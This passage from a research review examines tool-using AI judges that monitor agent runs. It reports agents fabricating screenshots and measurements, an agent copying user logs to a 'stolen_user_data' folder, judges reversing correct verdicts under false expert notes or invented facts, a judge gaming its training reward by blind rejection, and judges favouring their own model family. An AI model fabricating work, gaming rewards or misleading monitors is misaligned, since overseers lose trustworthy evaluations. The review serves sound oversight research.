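Setia and colleagues recommend keeping the two judges' verdicts separate and escalating disagreements. The judges disagreed on 24 of the 147 OS-Harm runs that both judged. The trajectory judge was right in 8 of the 9 cases where only it reported harm, while the state judge was right in 6 of its 15. If a person reviewed those 24 runs, 15% of the remaining verdicts would be wrong, compared with 20% if a developer accepted the union of the two verdicts on every run. Both judges can still miss harm, since 14 of the 85 runs they agreed were harmless were in fact harmful.

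### One judge with both sources, or two judges?

Setia and colleagues conclude that a single judge should not be given everything, although that would be simpler. The combined judge found 102 of the 127 harms, while the union of the separate judges' findings included 109. Five of the seven extra harms were in OS-Harm, and one was in each of the other two sets.

They attribute the difference to how much each judge investigated. On OS-Harm, the state judge made an average of 24.1 tool calls per run, and the combined judge made 12.6. The averages for calls that gathered evidence were 18.5 and 7.4. The combined judge apparently investigated less because it already had an account of what happened. In one browser task, the state judge found the harm and the combined judge missed it, although both had the same tools.

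The drop in effort on OS-Harm is too large and consistent to be chance, but it may not explain the missed harms. The combined judge found slightly more harms than the state judge (102 versus 99), although the paper's abstract claims the combined judge missed more. One of the combined judge's tools could return the agent's reasoning, code and the screen in a single call, so it may have needed fewer calls. The drop was also smaller elsewhere, from 9.8 steps to 7.3 on the browser tasks and from 5.8 to 5.0 on the file tasks.

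The union also benefits from having two attempts. If a judge's verdicts vary between attempts, reporting harm when either attempt finds it will catch more harms, even if both use the same evidence. Setia and colleagues ran each judge only once per run, so they would need to compare the union with two attempts by the combined judge to separate the effect of a second source from that of a second attempt.

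The case for two judges also looks weaker with a second judge model, GPT-4.1. On 73 OS-Harm runs, 30 of them harmful, the union found 25 harms and raised 8 false alarms, while the combined judge found 23 and raised 6, so neither is clearly better. Two judges also cost more to run than one. Their strongest advantage is probably that a developer can see when they disagree.

### Can the wording of the task mislead the judge?

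A trajectory usually includes the instructions given to the agent, and whoever writes them can make a harmful action sound legitimate. Setia and colleagues tested this with two file tasks. In one, the agent had to copy a user's access log into a folder called `stolen_user_data`. The harmful command and its result were identical in every run, and only the surrounding instructions and the report requested from the agent changed. They ran each version six times.

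| Version of the task | Harms found by the trajectory judge |
|---|---|
| Bare command | 4 of 6 |
| Brief operating instructions, one-line confirmation | 3 of 6 |
| Same instructions, summary of the work | 2 of 6 |
| Same instructions, statement of compliance | 4 of 6 |
| Claim of full authorisation, statement of compliance | 1 of 6 |

In the last version, the instructions claimed that the work took place in an isolated lab, under an authorised procedure led by a security engineer. With this claim added, the trajectory judge's catches fell from four to one. The whole drop came from the access-log task, where the judge went from three catches in three runs to none. Neither drop is statistically significant (p = 0.24 for both tasks together and 0.10 for the access-log task), so the test suggests a weakness but can't establish one. Asking the agent for a more reassuring report, with the instructions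 unchanged, had no clear effect.

The trajectory judge's explanations give some support to the idea that framing matters. The judge missed 31 harms across the file and browser tasks. Its explanations mentioned that the agent had acted as instructed in 16 of those cases, and that the operation was routine in 11. For the 35 harms it caught, one explanation mentioned instructions and none mentioned routine operations. However, the researchers counted keywords and didn't check by hand whether these considerations had decided the verdicts.

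The state judge and the combined judge both found the harm in all 30 runs, even though the combined judge also had the trajectory. This supports giving a single judge both sources, because inspecting the environment seems to have kept the combined judge from being misled by the trajectory's wording. However, a judge should not always ignore a claim of authorisation. If the claim were true, copying the log might be legitimate, and the judge would need evidence from outside the environment to know that.

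### Three designs in use

#### StateAct checks the result without the agent's account

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for computer-use agents that work mainly through code. When the agent declares a task done, a "finish gate" starts a separate check. The gate receives the original instruction and can inspect the machine, but it has no access to the agent's messages, plan or reasons for finishing. It must find the actual file or database that the task concerns, and it can't rely on a side file that the agent created. If it rejects the work, the agent gets a description of the problem and can try again, up to three times.

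In one case, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The downloaded file contained all 14, but the gate found only 8 in the calendar's own storage.

The gate is good at finding missing or unsaved work and poor at finding wrong answers. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks, it made final decisions on 105. It passed 28 of the 29 fully successful results but also 68 of the 76 that fell short, so its balanced accuracy was about 54%, barely above the 50% it would get by passing everything. Eight of its nine final rejections were correct.

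These figures understate the gate's value to the agent, because they count only the final verdict, after any repairs. The gate sent 28 tasks back at least once, and six of those ended in full success. The agent fully completed 26.9% of the tasks with the gate and 23.1% without it, a difference of four tasks that could partly be luck. Some of the 68 imperfect results that the gate passed were also mostly correct, but the benchmark counts a task as successful only if everything is right.

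Yang and colleagues estimate that a check for missing or misplaced work could have caught only 14 of the 68. Most of the others had wrong values or faulty reasoning. If the agent misreads a source, the gate may misread it in the same way, and it has no correct answer to compare with. The trajectory might help in some of these cases, for example by showing that the agent took a figure from an outdated email. But it might also lead the gate to accept the figure. The study did not test a gate that could see the trajectory.

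#### APEX-Agents compares the output with expert criteria

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, receives the task, the agent's output, a log of the changes the agent made, and one criterion at a time. It doesn't see the trajectory or make any checks of its own.

The judge agreed with human experts, who could not see its verdicts, on 98.5% of 747 labels. It accepted 208 of the 212 criteria that the outputs met and only 7 of the 535 that they did not. This is far better than StateAct's gate, although both work without the agent's account. The judge probably did better because its criteria were written by experts who knew what a correct answer should contain, while the gate had only the instruction.

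The tasks are also easier to judge. In 422 of the 480, the agent only has to reply with a message, such as a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, so the judge sees the whole result. Vidgen and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy separately for the 58 tasks that require a file. Their judge is part of Archipelago, which Dücker and colleagues found much less accurate on personal-assistant tasks than on banking ones.

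A log of changes can contain evidence of harm that the judge's criteria don't cover, because they include only what a task requires. Agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs, although no task required a deletion. A run could meet every criterion even if the agent had deleted something important.

Vidgen and colleagues give another reason for withholding the trajectory. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, is also one of the agents in the benchmark, and they expect it to favour its own work less if it can't see how an agent reached its answer. On its own outputs, the judge wrongly accepted one of 84 criteria, in line with its record on other agents. They did not test a judge that could see the trajectory, so it's unclear how much withholding the trajectory helped.

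#### WeaveBench reads the trajectory to detect fabricated work

The 114 tasks in *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) require an agent to combine a graphical desktop with the command line. Many also require screenshots as proof of work, which the agent could fake. The benchmark's judge opens the submitted files and also searches the trajectory for nine kinds of shortcut, including drawing a fake application window, typing in a measurement the agent never made, and presenting crops of one screenshot as separate views.

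Let d be the correctness of the submitted work and q the average of eight ratings, which cover matters such as tool use and the authenticity of the evidence. The score is then

s = 0 if the judge finds a shortcut; otherwise s = min(q, d)

A run passes if s is at least 0.8. The minimum prevents a good process from making up for poor work. To set the score to 0, the judge must quote evidence from the trajectory and be at least 85% confident.

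Li and colleagues also scored the runs with a judge that saw only the submitted work. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of the tasks with that judge and 33.3% with the full judge, a difference of 23 tasks. Across four GPT models, the full judge lowered the pass rate by 10 to 20 percentage points. The agents had been told not to fabricate screenshots and could submit a note explaining why one was missing.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the trajectory, because the judge that saw only the submitted work also didn't search for shortcuts or apply the rule that sets the score to 0. Some shortcuts might be visible in the files alone, such as two supposedly different screenshots that are identical. The rule also gives an agent that repairs a program but fakes one required screenshot the same 0 as an agent that fakes everything.

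The false alarm rate is also unknown. A co-author spot-checked the judge's verdicts, but the study doesn't report how often the judge agreed with people. If the judge wrongly flagged some agents for cheating, part of the 20-point drop would come from the judge's errors. Still, a judge can probably detect some kinds of fabrication, such as a made-up but plausible measurement, only by reading the trajectory.

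### From harm to task success

The agent's record and the final state should contain different evidence about task success, as they do about harm, because they record different things. The earlier examples of unsaved files and misleading messages were all about success. The recall figures and the case for a union are harder to apply to task success.

One piece of evidence can establish harm, but success requires evidence that the agent met every requirement. The cautious approach is to report harm if either judge reports it, but to pass a run only if both judges pass it. Requiring both to pass a run makes false rejections more common.

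Setia and colleagues also had their judges decide whether each OS-Harm run completed its task. These are the results with the DeepSeek model:

| Judge | Successful runs passed | Failed runs passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 26 of 49 | 3 of 101 | 75% |
| State | 34 of 49 | 10 of 98 | 80% |
| Combined | 30 of 49 | 1 of 101 | 80% |

If a run had to satisfy both the trajectory judge and the state judge, at most 26 of the 49 successful runs would pass. If either verdict were enough, at least 10 failed runs would pass. The combined judge passed 30 successful runs and only one failed run. With GPT-4.1, it also had the highest F1 on task success. None of the paired differences between judges were statistically significant, but these results give no sign that splitting the sources between two judges would be better.

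The pass rates for successful runs may be low partly because the judges were told that it was better to fail a successful run than to pass a failed one. Different instructions could change how often they make each error.

In the 2024 study by Zhuge and colleagues, adding the trajectory also helped a judge that could already open the workspace, though only slightly and for two of the three agents. That judge followed a largely fixed procedure, so seeing the trajectory could not lead it to skip opening the files. A developer who gives one judge both sources could do the same by requiring it to run certain checks on the final state before it sees the trajectory.

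## Why do judges err with the evidence in front of them, and what helps?

A judge can run the right checks, read the results correctly and still return the wrong verdict. The judges that missed side effects in AgentHorizon, for instance, had the whole recording available. The best-documented cause is that judges often adopt someone else's verdict over their own findings when the prompt contains one. A one-line warning prevented most of these errors in the one judge model that researchers tried it on. Judges can also learn to guess instead of testing, but this happens less if training rewards evidence that a program can confirm. Some errors vary from one attempt to the next. Some judges also favour work by their own model family, although the evidence comes mostly from transcript judges.

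### A false note from an expert

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a tool-using judge receives a false statement about the run. The study used four judge models and about 980 runs from five sets of tasks: three from AJ-Bench (files, databases and deep search), Terminal-Bench 2.0, and SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in open-source software. The judges had the full trajectory and tools for checking the result.

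Each judge assessed every run three times, and the majority counted as its original verdict. It then assessed the run three more times with one sentence added to its instructions, a claim that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. A judge that had passed the run was told that the expert found some requirements unmet, and a judge that had failed it was told that the expert found them all met. The harmful flip rate is the share of correct original verdicts that became wrong.

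| Judge | Harmful flip rate, average of five sets | Lowest and highest set | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with the note on every run | Accuracy with the note only where the judge had been right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40% | 36–48% | 76.3% | 62.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 12–77% | 72.1% | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 6–48% | 70.5% | 62.8% | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 3–27% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 66.8% |

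The paper's headline figure, that the note overturns "up to 40%" of correct verdicts, matches the average for Opus 4.7. Some individual results were much worse, such as Qwen3-235B reversing 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on the database tasks. Opus was the most accurate judge without the note, but the least accurate when the note appeared only in cases Opus had judged correctly.

When the note appeared on every run, it also led the judges to correct some wrong verdicts. Sonnet lost 78 correct verdicts and gained 81, so its accuracy hardly changed, while Opus's accuracy fell 14 points. Brown and colleagues treat these results as the effect of an outdated or mistaken note that could point either way. That probably overstates the harm, because their note contradicted the judge every time. A note with a random verdict would agree with the judge about half the time and presumably change little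 in those cases, so Opus might lose only about seven points.

Some of the flips may also be due to chance. Taking the majority of three attempts reduces random variation but doesn't remove it, and Brown and colleagues don't report how many verdicts changed between two sets of three attempts without the note. A weaker version of the note, in which a reviewer admits to having "only skimmed this quickly", flipped 11% of correct verdicts on average. Random variation could explain part of that 11%, but it can't easily explain the 40%.

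#### The 200 database rows

In one task, an agent had to add 200 customers to a music shop's database. The judge without the note counted the new rows and confirmed that their ID numbers ran from 60 to 259. It checked that the fax field was empty and that each customer had the right support representative, and it compared several records with the source data. It correctly passed the run, with 99% confidence.

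The second judge received a note saying that a domain expert had verified that the agent had definitely not succeeded, which was more emphatic than the wording in the main experiment. It ran similar checks and found the same 200 rows. It then recounted the source data, looking for an explanation of the expert's claim, and found none. The judge wrote that the database strongly indicated success, but concluded, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." It marked the run as a failure with 70% confidence.

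Deferring to an expert is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a judge is right about 75% of runs, an expert is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the expert is right three times out of four (0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, compared with 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075). A judge that couldn't tell the note was false therefore had some reason to take it seriously. But in the database case, the judge reached the wrong verdict after counting the rows. If that evidence justified 99% confidence, the expert would be right in only 8% of disagreements, so the judge should have given the note much less weight.

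### Deference, invention and early stopping

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three kinds. For each flip, three language models compared the judge's investigations with and without the note and voted on what had gone wrong. The analysis also covered other ratings, such as how complete the work was.

In deference, which the paper calls over-trust, the judge reaches the right conclusion and then overrides it. This accounted for 75% of the harmful flips by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet. (The paper's introduction and an appendix attribute the 75% to Opus 4.6, but the section describing this analysis and the main results tables name Opus 4.7, so 4.6 is probably a slip.) The judge deferred openly in the database case, but in other cases it found a pretext. One judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 21 files into new folders, then failed the run because some of the placements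 were "debatable".

Invention, or hallucination, means the judge makes up a fact or requirement to justify the change. In one case, an agent had sorted nine files into folders by size, and the judge confirmed that all nine were in the right place. The judge then claimed that the agent had worked in a backup folder and that the real check would look elsewhere. But the judge's own command had shown that the backup folder was the workspace under evaluation.

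Early stopping, or under-investigation, means that the judge skips a decisive check. One task asked for an analysis of a database of about 300,000 employees, but the agent had built its own tables with 12 rows and analysed those. Without a note claiming success, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. With the note, it saw the real tables listed but never opened them, made 11 tool calls instead of 30, and rated the work 95% complete. Early stopping made up 11% of harmful flips for the two Claude judges and 23% for all four judges together. Invention made up the remaining flips for the Claude judges, roughly a fifth of their total. The two open-weight judges had a more even mix of the three kinds.

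Three people also labelled 97 flips in pass-or-fail verdicts without seeing the models' labels. By majority, they attributed 73% to deference, 18% to early stopping and 9% to invention. The models agreed with them on 74% of the flips but labelled 26 as invention, compared with the people's nine. Brown and colleagues report that invention is most common in pass-or-fail verdicts, and suggest that a judge has to fabricate something when the facts are easy to check. The human labels weaken this explanation, because much of the pattern may come from the models' labelling.

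#### Do longer investigations help?

When they took more turns, the two Claude judges flipped more often (correlations of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet), while the open-weight judges flipped less often (−0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen). Some of the open-weight judges' errors may have come from stopping early, which would explain the negative correlations.

Brown and colleagues conclude that prompting the Claude judges to look harder can't fix their errors, but the evidence doesn't establish this because the researchers didn't control how long the judges investigated. Difficult runs probably take more turns and leave more room for doubt. A judge may also take extra turns because the note conflicts with what it found, as the second judge did when it recounted the source data. Correlations of this size explain only about 5% of the variation in flips. Still, more searching probably won't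 help a judge that already has the answer.

### Which notes do the most damage?

False claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success on four of the five sets.

| Correct verdicts overturned | False claim of failure | False claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Deep search | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

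One possible reason is that a claim of failure is harder to disprove. A single fault refutes the claim that an agent met every requirement. But if the note says that something is missing, the judge can never rule out that it overlooked a requirement. Brown and colleagues suggest that SWE-bench runs often include tests the agent had already passed, which would make a claim of failure less convincing. They also suspect that some of this well-known benchmark was in the models' training data.

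The wording of the note matters too. In a separate experiment, Sonnet 4.6 examined failed runs and marked which of seven or nine types of error the agent had made. When given a note stating that an expert had found all of these errors, Sonnet added 46% to 65% of the ones it had left unmarked. It added only 22% to 24% when the note was worded as a request to verify the errors. In other variations, changing the source from a domain expert to an earlier model judge reduced the effect from 80% to 38%, and changing "definitely" to "possibly" reduced it from 62% to 22%. There were no reference labels for the error types, so some of the additions may have been correct. Still, a developer who wants a judge to use earlier findings should probably present them as questions to check, without citing an authority.

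Text in the workspace or trajectory can also mislead a judge, but the note had less effect when Brown and colleagues put it in the recorded run instead of the judge's instructions.

### Attempts to protect the judge

Brown and colleagues tried four mitigations on Sonnet 4.6:

- **Warning:** one line tells the judge that any earlier review may be unreliable, and that it should reach its own conclusion from the evidence.
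- **Cited evidence:** the judge writes its own list of requirements and must cite something it observed for each one.
- **Learned instructions:** the judge receives a page of advice drawn from its past mistakes.
- **Second review:** another model pass, without tools, overturns a "fail" verdict that doesn't cite a specific observed failure.

A helpful flip is a wrong verdict that the note corrects. The last column combines both kinds of flip for a judge that gets 75% of runs right and always receives a note contradicting its verdict.

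| Mitigation | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −6 points |
| Warning | 5% | 12% | −1 point |
| Cited evidence | 16% | 19% | −7 points |
| Learned instructions | 8% | 13% | −3 points |
| Second review | 16% | 29% | −5 points |

(The starting rates differ from Sonnet's results in the main experiment, where harmful and helpful flips cancelled out, so the last column is useful only for comparing the mitigations.)

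The warning removes most of the damage when measured by the number of runs affected. It cut helpful flips by 18 percentage points and harmful flips by 13. Brown and colleagues emphasise the larger cut to helpful flips, which makes the warning look worse than it is. Sonnet was right about three times as often as it was wrong, so each point of harmful flips affects about three times as many runs as a point of helpful flips.

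Many of the lost corrections were also lucky. Across the four judges, in 29% of helpful flips the judge simply deferred to a note that happened to be right. In another 38%, it reinterpreted evidence it already had. In the remaining 33%, it made a new and decisive check, and a good mitigation would keep these corrections. In one such case, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's list of favourites, but the website blocked the judge. Without the note, the judge assumed the claim was true. When a note said the work was incomplete, the judge found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film wasn't on the list.

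Asking judges for evidence helped surprisingly little, because a judge that defers has usually found the evidence already and can still cite a debatable detail as the reason for failing the run.

These results come from a blunt note, and a subtler hint might have a different effect. The researchers also wrote the warning and the learned instructions knowing what kind of note these had to counter. The learned instructions state that "expert already reviewed this" is not evidence, although an appendix describes them as naming no specific cue. Sonnet was the least susceptible of the four judges, so the warning may work less well on the others.

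The simplest precaution may be to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt. If a developer wants to use them, the judge could record its own verdict before seeing the earlier one. Brown and colleagues did not test this.

### Teaching a judge to test instead of guess

A judge may also fail to look for evidence because its training rewarded guessing. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, ran into this problem while training ARBITER, a judge for programs written to solve competitive programming problems. (The reverse problem, of agents that learn to exploit a judge, arises when the judge's verdicts train the agent.)

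ARBITER receives a problem statement and a program, and judges whether the program is correct. It can run code in a sandbox, but it can't see the official tests or a correct solution. It returns a verdict and an explanation. If it rejects the program for any reason other than a failure to compile, it also supplies a short script that generates a counterexample, an input on which the program should fail.

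Deng and colleagues first tried rewarding the judge only for a correct verdict during training. The reward rose, but accuracy on a separate validation set stayed between 56% and 58%. Average tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to less than one, and the share of attempts with no tool calls rose from 45% to over 70%. The likely reason is that 85% of the training programs were faulty, so a judge could earn 85% of the maximum reward by rejecting every program without running any code.

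The remedy was to give the judge very little reward for a correct rejection unless it could prove the program wrong with a counterexample script. After the judge answers, separate software runs the script, checks that the input is legal, and compares the program's behaviour with that of a correct solution.

| Result for a faulty program | Reward added |
|---|---|
| The judge rejects it | 0.05 |
| The counterexample script runs | 0.05 |
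| The input is legal | 0.10 |
| The program fails on the input | 0.75 |
| The judge names the right type of failure | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 |

Under this scheme, a judge that rejected everything without evidence would average only about 0.04 per program. Accepting a correct program still earns 1.00 without proof, because failing to find a counterexample can't show that a program is correct. A judge that accepted everything would therefore average 0.15, more than for blind rejection but far less than it could earn by finding faults.

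An input that passes this check can even expose a bug that the official tests missed. One program had earned full marks on a problem about arrays with minimum and maximum constraints. It used 0 to mean "no constraint", but 0 was also a legal value. ARBITER detected this conflict and produced a one-element example for which the program wrongly reported that no solution existed.

#### Results

The main test used 900 programs, of which a third were correct, so a judge that rejected every program would score about 67%. The last row also includes 1,525 faulty programs from another benchmark.

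| | Base model, no tools | Base model, tools | ARBITER | GPT-5.5, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy, easier problems | 66.4% | 85.6% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Verdict accuracy, harder problems | 64.6% | 65.3% | 84.5% | 90.8% |
| Faulty programs broken by a counterexample | 16.1% | 40.6% | 62.7% | 81.5% |

Training raised the base model's overall verdict accuracy with tools from 71.4% to 87.4%. ARBITER is fairly small, at 35 billion parameters, and some larger models did better without tools. Besides GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 broke 75.7% of the faulty programs and GLM-5.2 broke 66.3%.

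On the harder problems, most of the improvement came from rejecting faulty programs. The overall accuracy and acceptance rate imply that training raised the share of faulty programs rejected from about 67% to 93%. ARBITER still rejected 33% of correct programs, down from 39%. Deng and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each wrong acceptance. In an early comparison on harder problems, this raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 78% to 81%, but lowered the share of correct programs that were accepted from 77% to 63%, so they left the penalty out.

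Rewarding the counterexample also seems to encourage accurate explanations, although the explanations earned no reward for being right. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of ARBITER's explanations and found 83% correct. Among programs that compiled, the counterexample worked for 72% of correct explanations that included one and 10% of wrong or empty ones.

#### Could this work for other tasks?

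The customer file would allow a similar check. A judge that reports duplicates could give the numbers of two identical rows, and a short program could compare the rows. This is stricter than the citations that Brown and colleagues required, since the program would reject an invented duplicate. It might protect a judge from a false claim of failure, because the judge would have no genuine duplicate to submit. Nobody has tested this combination.

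The method is harder to apply when a requirement calls for judgment, such as whether an agent filed a document in a sensible folder. It also depends on trustworthy software to check the evidence. For each of the 39 problems in their main test, Deng and colleagues had experienced programmers write a program to check whether inputs were valid, and they had official solutions to compare against. Most agents' tasks come with neither a program like this nor an official solution.

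### How much do repeated verdicts vary?

Some judges are very consistent. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an evaluation agent graded 556 rubric items in three separate sessions and gave 553 the same label each time. *WebCoder* (2026) reports slightly more variation in a judge of web applications. Its three grades were identical for 89.8% of 999 checklist items, differed by one grade for 8.8%, and differed by two or more for 1.4%.

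Others are much less stable. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 made the same set of comparisons three times and picked the same winner all three times in 76.3% of cases. In *VeeReview* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 19 proposed code changes three times each, and the overall score stayed the same for only five. The parts of the score that the model judged changed in 26% to 39% of reruns, while the part decided by a fixed rule never changed.

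Small variations in item grades can add up to a large variation in the final result. If each item has an 89.8% chance of getting the same grade three times, and the items are independent, a task with 27 items would get three identical sets of grades about 5% of the time (0.898²⁷). At the 99.5% consistency of the evaluation agent in *Continual Learning Exam*, this would happen 86% of the time. If every item must pass, one changed grade can reverse the verdict.

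Averages over many runs vary less than verdicts on single runs because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a judge assessed the same recorded runs three times, and the agents' success rates had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. That is good enough for most comparisons between agents, but it doesn't show that the verdict on any particular run is stable.

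A more capable model isn't necessarily a more consistent judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of transcript judges, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% to 0.24% of its verdicts when judgments were repeated, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%.

A developer can reduce this variation by taking a majority vote over repeated judgments, but the benefit may be small. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 runs eight times each and reached the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of them. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. When Deng and colleagues used ARBITER to choose the best of several programs, reviewing each program eight times instead of once raised the success rate by 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points.

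Voting can't remove an error that the judge makes every time, and *Trace2Eval* warns that grades that stay the same when repeated can still disagree with human grades. The false expert note produced such errors. In one case from Brown and colleagues, an agent's answer named a Wikipedia page and gave a footnote but no visible link. The judge passed the answer in all three attempts without the note and failed it in all three with the note.

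### Do judges favour their own model family?

Transcript judges often favor answers from their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked eight answers to medical questions without knowing which models had written them. Judges placed the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions closer to first than judges from other families did. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found the same tendency in four judges of customer-service conversations, strongest in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much weaker in GPT-5.

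A judge may also rate its own family highly because that family's work is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses earlier research showing that a simple comparison of scores can mix the two explanations. One way to separate them is to have two judges score the same work. *GAUGE* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 as judges of conversations with agents. It calculated

(C_Claude − G_Claude) − (C_other − G_other)

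where C is the average score from the Claude judge, G is the average from the GPT judge, and the subscripts show whose agents they were scoring. If the Claude judge were simply more generous to everyone, the result would be zero. It was 0.75 on a seven-point scale. This could mean that the Claude judge overrated Claude agents, that the GPT judge underrated them relative to the others, or both. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.92).

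Judges that test the finished work have shown less sign of this bias, though few studies have checked. The judge in *EvoWeb* (2026) tests web applications in a browser and runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is also one of the agents under test. *EvoWeb* repeated the evaluation with judges from three other developers and found no self-preference. Each of these judges reversed the order of only two or three pairs of agents, all with nearly equal scores. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5 rescored 30 pieces of work that Sonnet had judged. One judge was more lenient overall, but neither favoured its own family of models. With only five pieces of work per model, though, the study could easily have missed a modest bias.

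Style preferences may affect a judge less when it tests working software, since a button either saves a form or doesn't. This is a guess, because none of these studies compared the same judge with and without tools.

Brown and colleagues raise the possibility that self-preference affected their results. Sonnet 4.6 had produced the runs for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and as a judge it flipped less often than Opus on both. But Sonnet also flipped less often than Opus on the three AJ-Bench sets, where various other models had done the work, so it may simply be less likely to defer.

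## What does it cost compared with human review?

In studies from 2026, a tool-using judge costs between 2 and 66 cents per run, while a person takes from 15 minutes to several hours. The widely repeated claim that such judges save 97% of the cost of human review comes from the 2024 study by Zhuge and colleagues and depends heavily on what they counted. The saving is usually large, but it shrinks when people check some of the judge's verdicts, which can easily cost more than the judge itself.

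### The 97% saving

In the DevAI study, three experts reported spending a total of 86.5 hours reviewing the work of three coding agents. Zhuge and colleagues priced this time at $15 an hour, or $1,297.50. The tool-using judge took 118 minutes and cost $30.58 in the model provider's API fees, saving 97.6% of the money and 97.7% of the time. These percentages are correct in the study's introduction but swapped in its cost section. Dong and colleagues cite a cut of about 97% in "evaluation cost" but illustrate it with a reduction in time, from 86 hours to 2.

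The 86.5 hours of human review produced a consensus that was better than the judge's verdicts. Three experts spent 58 hours reviewing separately (16.5, 19.5 and 22 hours), then debated for 9.5 hours, which adds 28.5 hours across the three of them. The judge matched the consensus only about as well as a single expert did, so it is fairer to compare its cost with that of one expert working alone, who took 19.3 hours on average, or $290. On that basis, the judge costs 89.5% less.

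The wage assumption has the opposite effect. Zhuge and colleagues assume that $15 an hour, which they call a minimum wage, would hire an AI expert. At $60 an hour, a single reviewer would cost $1,160 and the saving would be 97.4%. The headline figure may be about right, but only because the two assumptions roughly cancel out.

The study also doesn't say whether the judge's bill covers all three coding agents, as the human hours do. It uses "a full evaluation" both when giving the cost of the human review and when describing a run of a single agent on all 55 tasks. If the judge's bill covers only one agent, judging all three would cost about $92 and take nearly six hours.

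| Human review | Hours | Saving at $15 an hour | Saving at $60 an hour | At $15, if the bill covers one agent | At $60, if the bill covers one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts and a debate | 86.5 | 97.6% | 99.4% | 92.9% | 98.2% |
| Three experts, majority vote | 58 | 96.5% | 99.1% | 89.5% | 97.4% |
| One expert | 19.3 | 89.5% | 97.4% | 68.4% | 92.1% |

The transcript judge cost $29.63 and took 11 minutes. The tool-using judge cost only 3% more but took almost eleven times as long. Zhuge and colleagues explain that the transcript judge couldn't select the relevant material, so it had to process more text, which raised its cost. Both judges were cheap compared with the agents they assessed. Running one agent on all the tasks cost an average of $211 and took 14 hours.

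### What a run costs to judge in 2026

Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text or part of an image. A tool-using judge usually sends its accumulated notes back to the model at every step, so the provider charges for the same material repeatedly, although many providers discount text they have just processed. On AgentHorizon's recordings of desktop work, GPT-5.5 averaged 514,000 input tokens and 19 tool calls per recording.

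The table combines costs from Lù and colleagues, who ran the AgentHorizon tests, and from Setia and colleagues, whose judges looked for harm in recorded desktop runs.

| Judge | Recordings | Tool calls per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, state and trajectory | OS-Harm | 12.6 | $0.02 |
| DeepSeek, state only | OS-Harm | 24.1 | $0.04 |
| GPT-4.1, state and trajectory | OS-Harm | 14.9 | $0.27 |
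| GPT-4.1, state only | OS-Harm | 25.7 | $0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | AgentHorizon | 8.1 | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | AgentHorizon | 20.0 | $0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | AgentHorizon | 10.6 | $0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | AgentHorizon | 18.6 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | AgentHorizon | 24.2 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AgentHorizon | 9.2 | $0.66 |

The choice of model affects cost more than the amount of investigation does. The two state judges on OS-Harm made about the same number of calls, but GPT-4.1 cost 14 times as much as DeepSeek. GPT-4.1 was faster, at 90 seconds per run to DeepSeek's 148, but no more accurate. On the 73 runs used to compare the models, only GPT-4.1 was right about harm in 7 cases, and only DeepSeek was right in 9. On AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate tool-using judge and cost less than Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7. The three models that cost 9 to 12 cents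 were much less accurate.

Lù and colleagues list their open-weight judges at $0 because they ran the judges on their own hardware and so paid no API charge. A developer would still have to buy or rent the H100 graphics processors.

Using separate judges for the state and the trajectory costs more than using a single judge for both. Setia and colleagues put the difference at about 1.7 times, but that figure covers only the state judge with DeepSeek. With GPT-4.1, the ratio is nearly 1.9. Neither figure includes the trajectory judge's request, which a developer who wants both verdicts must also pay for.

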